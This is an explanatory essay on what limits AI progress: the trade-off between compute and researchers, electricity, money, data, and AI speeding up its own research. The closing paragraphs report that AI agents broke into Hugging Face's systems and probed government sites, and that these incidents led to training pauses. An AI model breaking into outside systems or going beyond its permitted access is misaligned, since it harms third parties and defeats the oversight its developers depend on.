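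The same formula can work in the other direction, because a laboratory with plenty of compute looks for methods that suit plentiful compute. Cunningham's group suggested that researchers with a fixed amount of compute would find different improvements, ones that make small training runs better. Small models offer some support for this. The group estimated that the training needed to match the largest GPT-2's prediction of text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, at a modest scale.

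### Compute as a tool of discovery

Compute also matters for finding new methods. A laboratory that compared small LSTMs with small transformers would have seen only a modest advantage for the transformers, and an idea that works only at large scale might look useless in a small test. Epoch AI estimated that 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training runs of its released models. The rest went into experiments and unreleased models. Chinese companies that published enough to allow an estimate had similar proportions.

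Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, listed 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. The most compute used for any one innovation doubled every year. Yet about half of the innovations would have been possible if their inventors had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

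Barnett's count weights every idea equally, but Gundlach's results suggest that a few ideas account for most of the gain. Google's researchers trained the original transformer on eight graphics processors in three and a half days, so discovering even the most important idea did not require a huge machine, although showing that transformers would keep improving did.

Compute was therefore probably the binding constraint on confirming and extending ideas more than on coming up with them. That fits Moravec's complaint about how slowly he could test changes to his robot.

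### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists would like to settle the question by measuring how easily a laboratory can replace compute with researchers, which they call the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu estimated it and got two contradictory values, 2.58 and −0.10. They reasoned that a laboratory that keeps its costs down will buy more compute per employee as compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, and that the size of this response reveals the elasticity. Their data were 27 observations of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

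The first version assumes that laboratories buy compute by the operation. The price per operation fell steeply relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even more steeply, which implies that compute and researchers replace each other easily. The second version instead counts the experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest model. Each of these became more expensive, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies went on paying for them, as they would if researchers were of little use without them. The estimated elasticity is below zero, which is impossible in the theory, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

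The weakest part of the data is the estimate of research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is about nine times the compute of the final runs. A constant error would not affect the result, because the method uses only changes over time. But the fixed ratio also keeps the number of large experiments a laboratory can run constant in their data, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledged that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

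Spending data can also be used to estimate how much each input contributes to research. If a company minimises its costs, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which 1 per cent more of that input raises research output. Epoch AI put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a large model, so 1 per cent more compute and other hardware should add about twice as much output as 1 per cent more staff, and cost about twice as much. The method assumes that the company has already balanced its spending, so that an extra dollar adds the same output whichever input it buys. It therefore cannot show that any one input is the binding constraint in terms of money.

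A direct experiment would be better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues proposed that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and compute, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No laboratory has published such results. Tadepalli also left the question open because his model excludes experiments that need compute, although he thought such experiments could hold AI research back.

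The question becomes more urgent when AI systems do the research, because they run on the same chips as the experiments. Cunningham's group calculated the conditions under which AI could speed up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had both been growing about threefold a year, so they assumed that 1 per cent more research effort produces 1 per cent better algorithms. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the index that Ho's group built. Each 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to it. For AI progress to sustain itself, one extra point has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

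Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at the company estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is 9 per cent a point. That is probably too high, since people tend to overrate such gains and engineering is only part of research. By this estimate, improvement would slow if the supply of compute and people stopped growing. The calculation doesn't show whether compute or people matter more, and it assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach's results contradict.

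The researchers also cited a test by METR of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of compute per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent. More compute would have helped the agents very little on that task, where better ideas were the scarce input.

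### What limits progress in 2025 and 2026

Different inputs seem to limit different parts of AI development. Chips are the clearest limit on the size of the largest training runs. By Epoch AI's count, the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both rates continued, the share of all AI chips used by the largest run would rise by about a third every year and nearly quintuple in five years. Companies also need the same chips for experiments, AI agents and paying customers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

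The supply of electricity limits where companies can put the chips. A rack of 72 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 180 megawatts before cooling, the output of a small power station. Companies can afford the power, but they also need a site, a grid connection and permission. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. These losses slow construction but don't stop it, and they will affect AI systems a year or more after the cancellations.

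Both depend on money. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for much of their spending. If compute is the bottleneck, then a large part of the shortage in 2026 exists because people are unwilling to invest even more. The economist Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has also raised the possibility that the economy as a whole won't grow fast enough to keep paying for it.

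The role of data is harder to judge. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of web text and paying people to create training problems. If he is right, part of the 54 per cent that the worked split assigns to algorithms comes from paid work by human experts. However, Epoch AI found in 2024 that most algorithmic gains let a model learn more from the same text, so a shortage of text would not stop progress. Both can be true, because filtering web text helps only once, while companies can keep commissioning new problems as long as they can think of useful ones.

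A shortage of ideas may limit the breadth of AI's abilities more than the speed of progress. Cunningham's group distinguished narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a measurable target, from broad ones that matter across the economy. Progress on narrow abilities can accelerate while broad ones still lack a method that learns efficiently in unfamiliar settings. In their model, improving the algorithms for narrow tasks does not by itself close that gap.

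In the summer of 2026, AI companies paused some training because of safety concerns rather than a lack of compute. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

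After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company had the chips, the electricity and a training method that worked, but it lacked a way to keep the agents inside their limits, so more compute alone would not have helped the paused runs. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These pauses cover only weeks out of 17 years, and chips that are not training can still serve customers.
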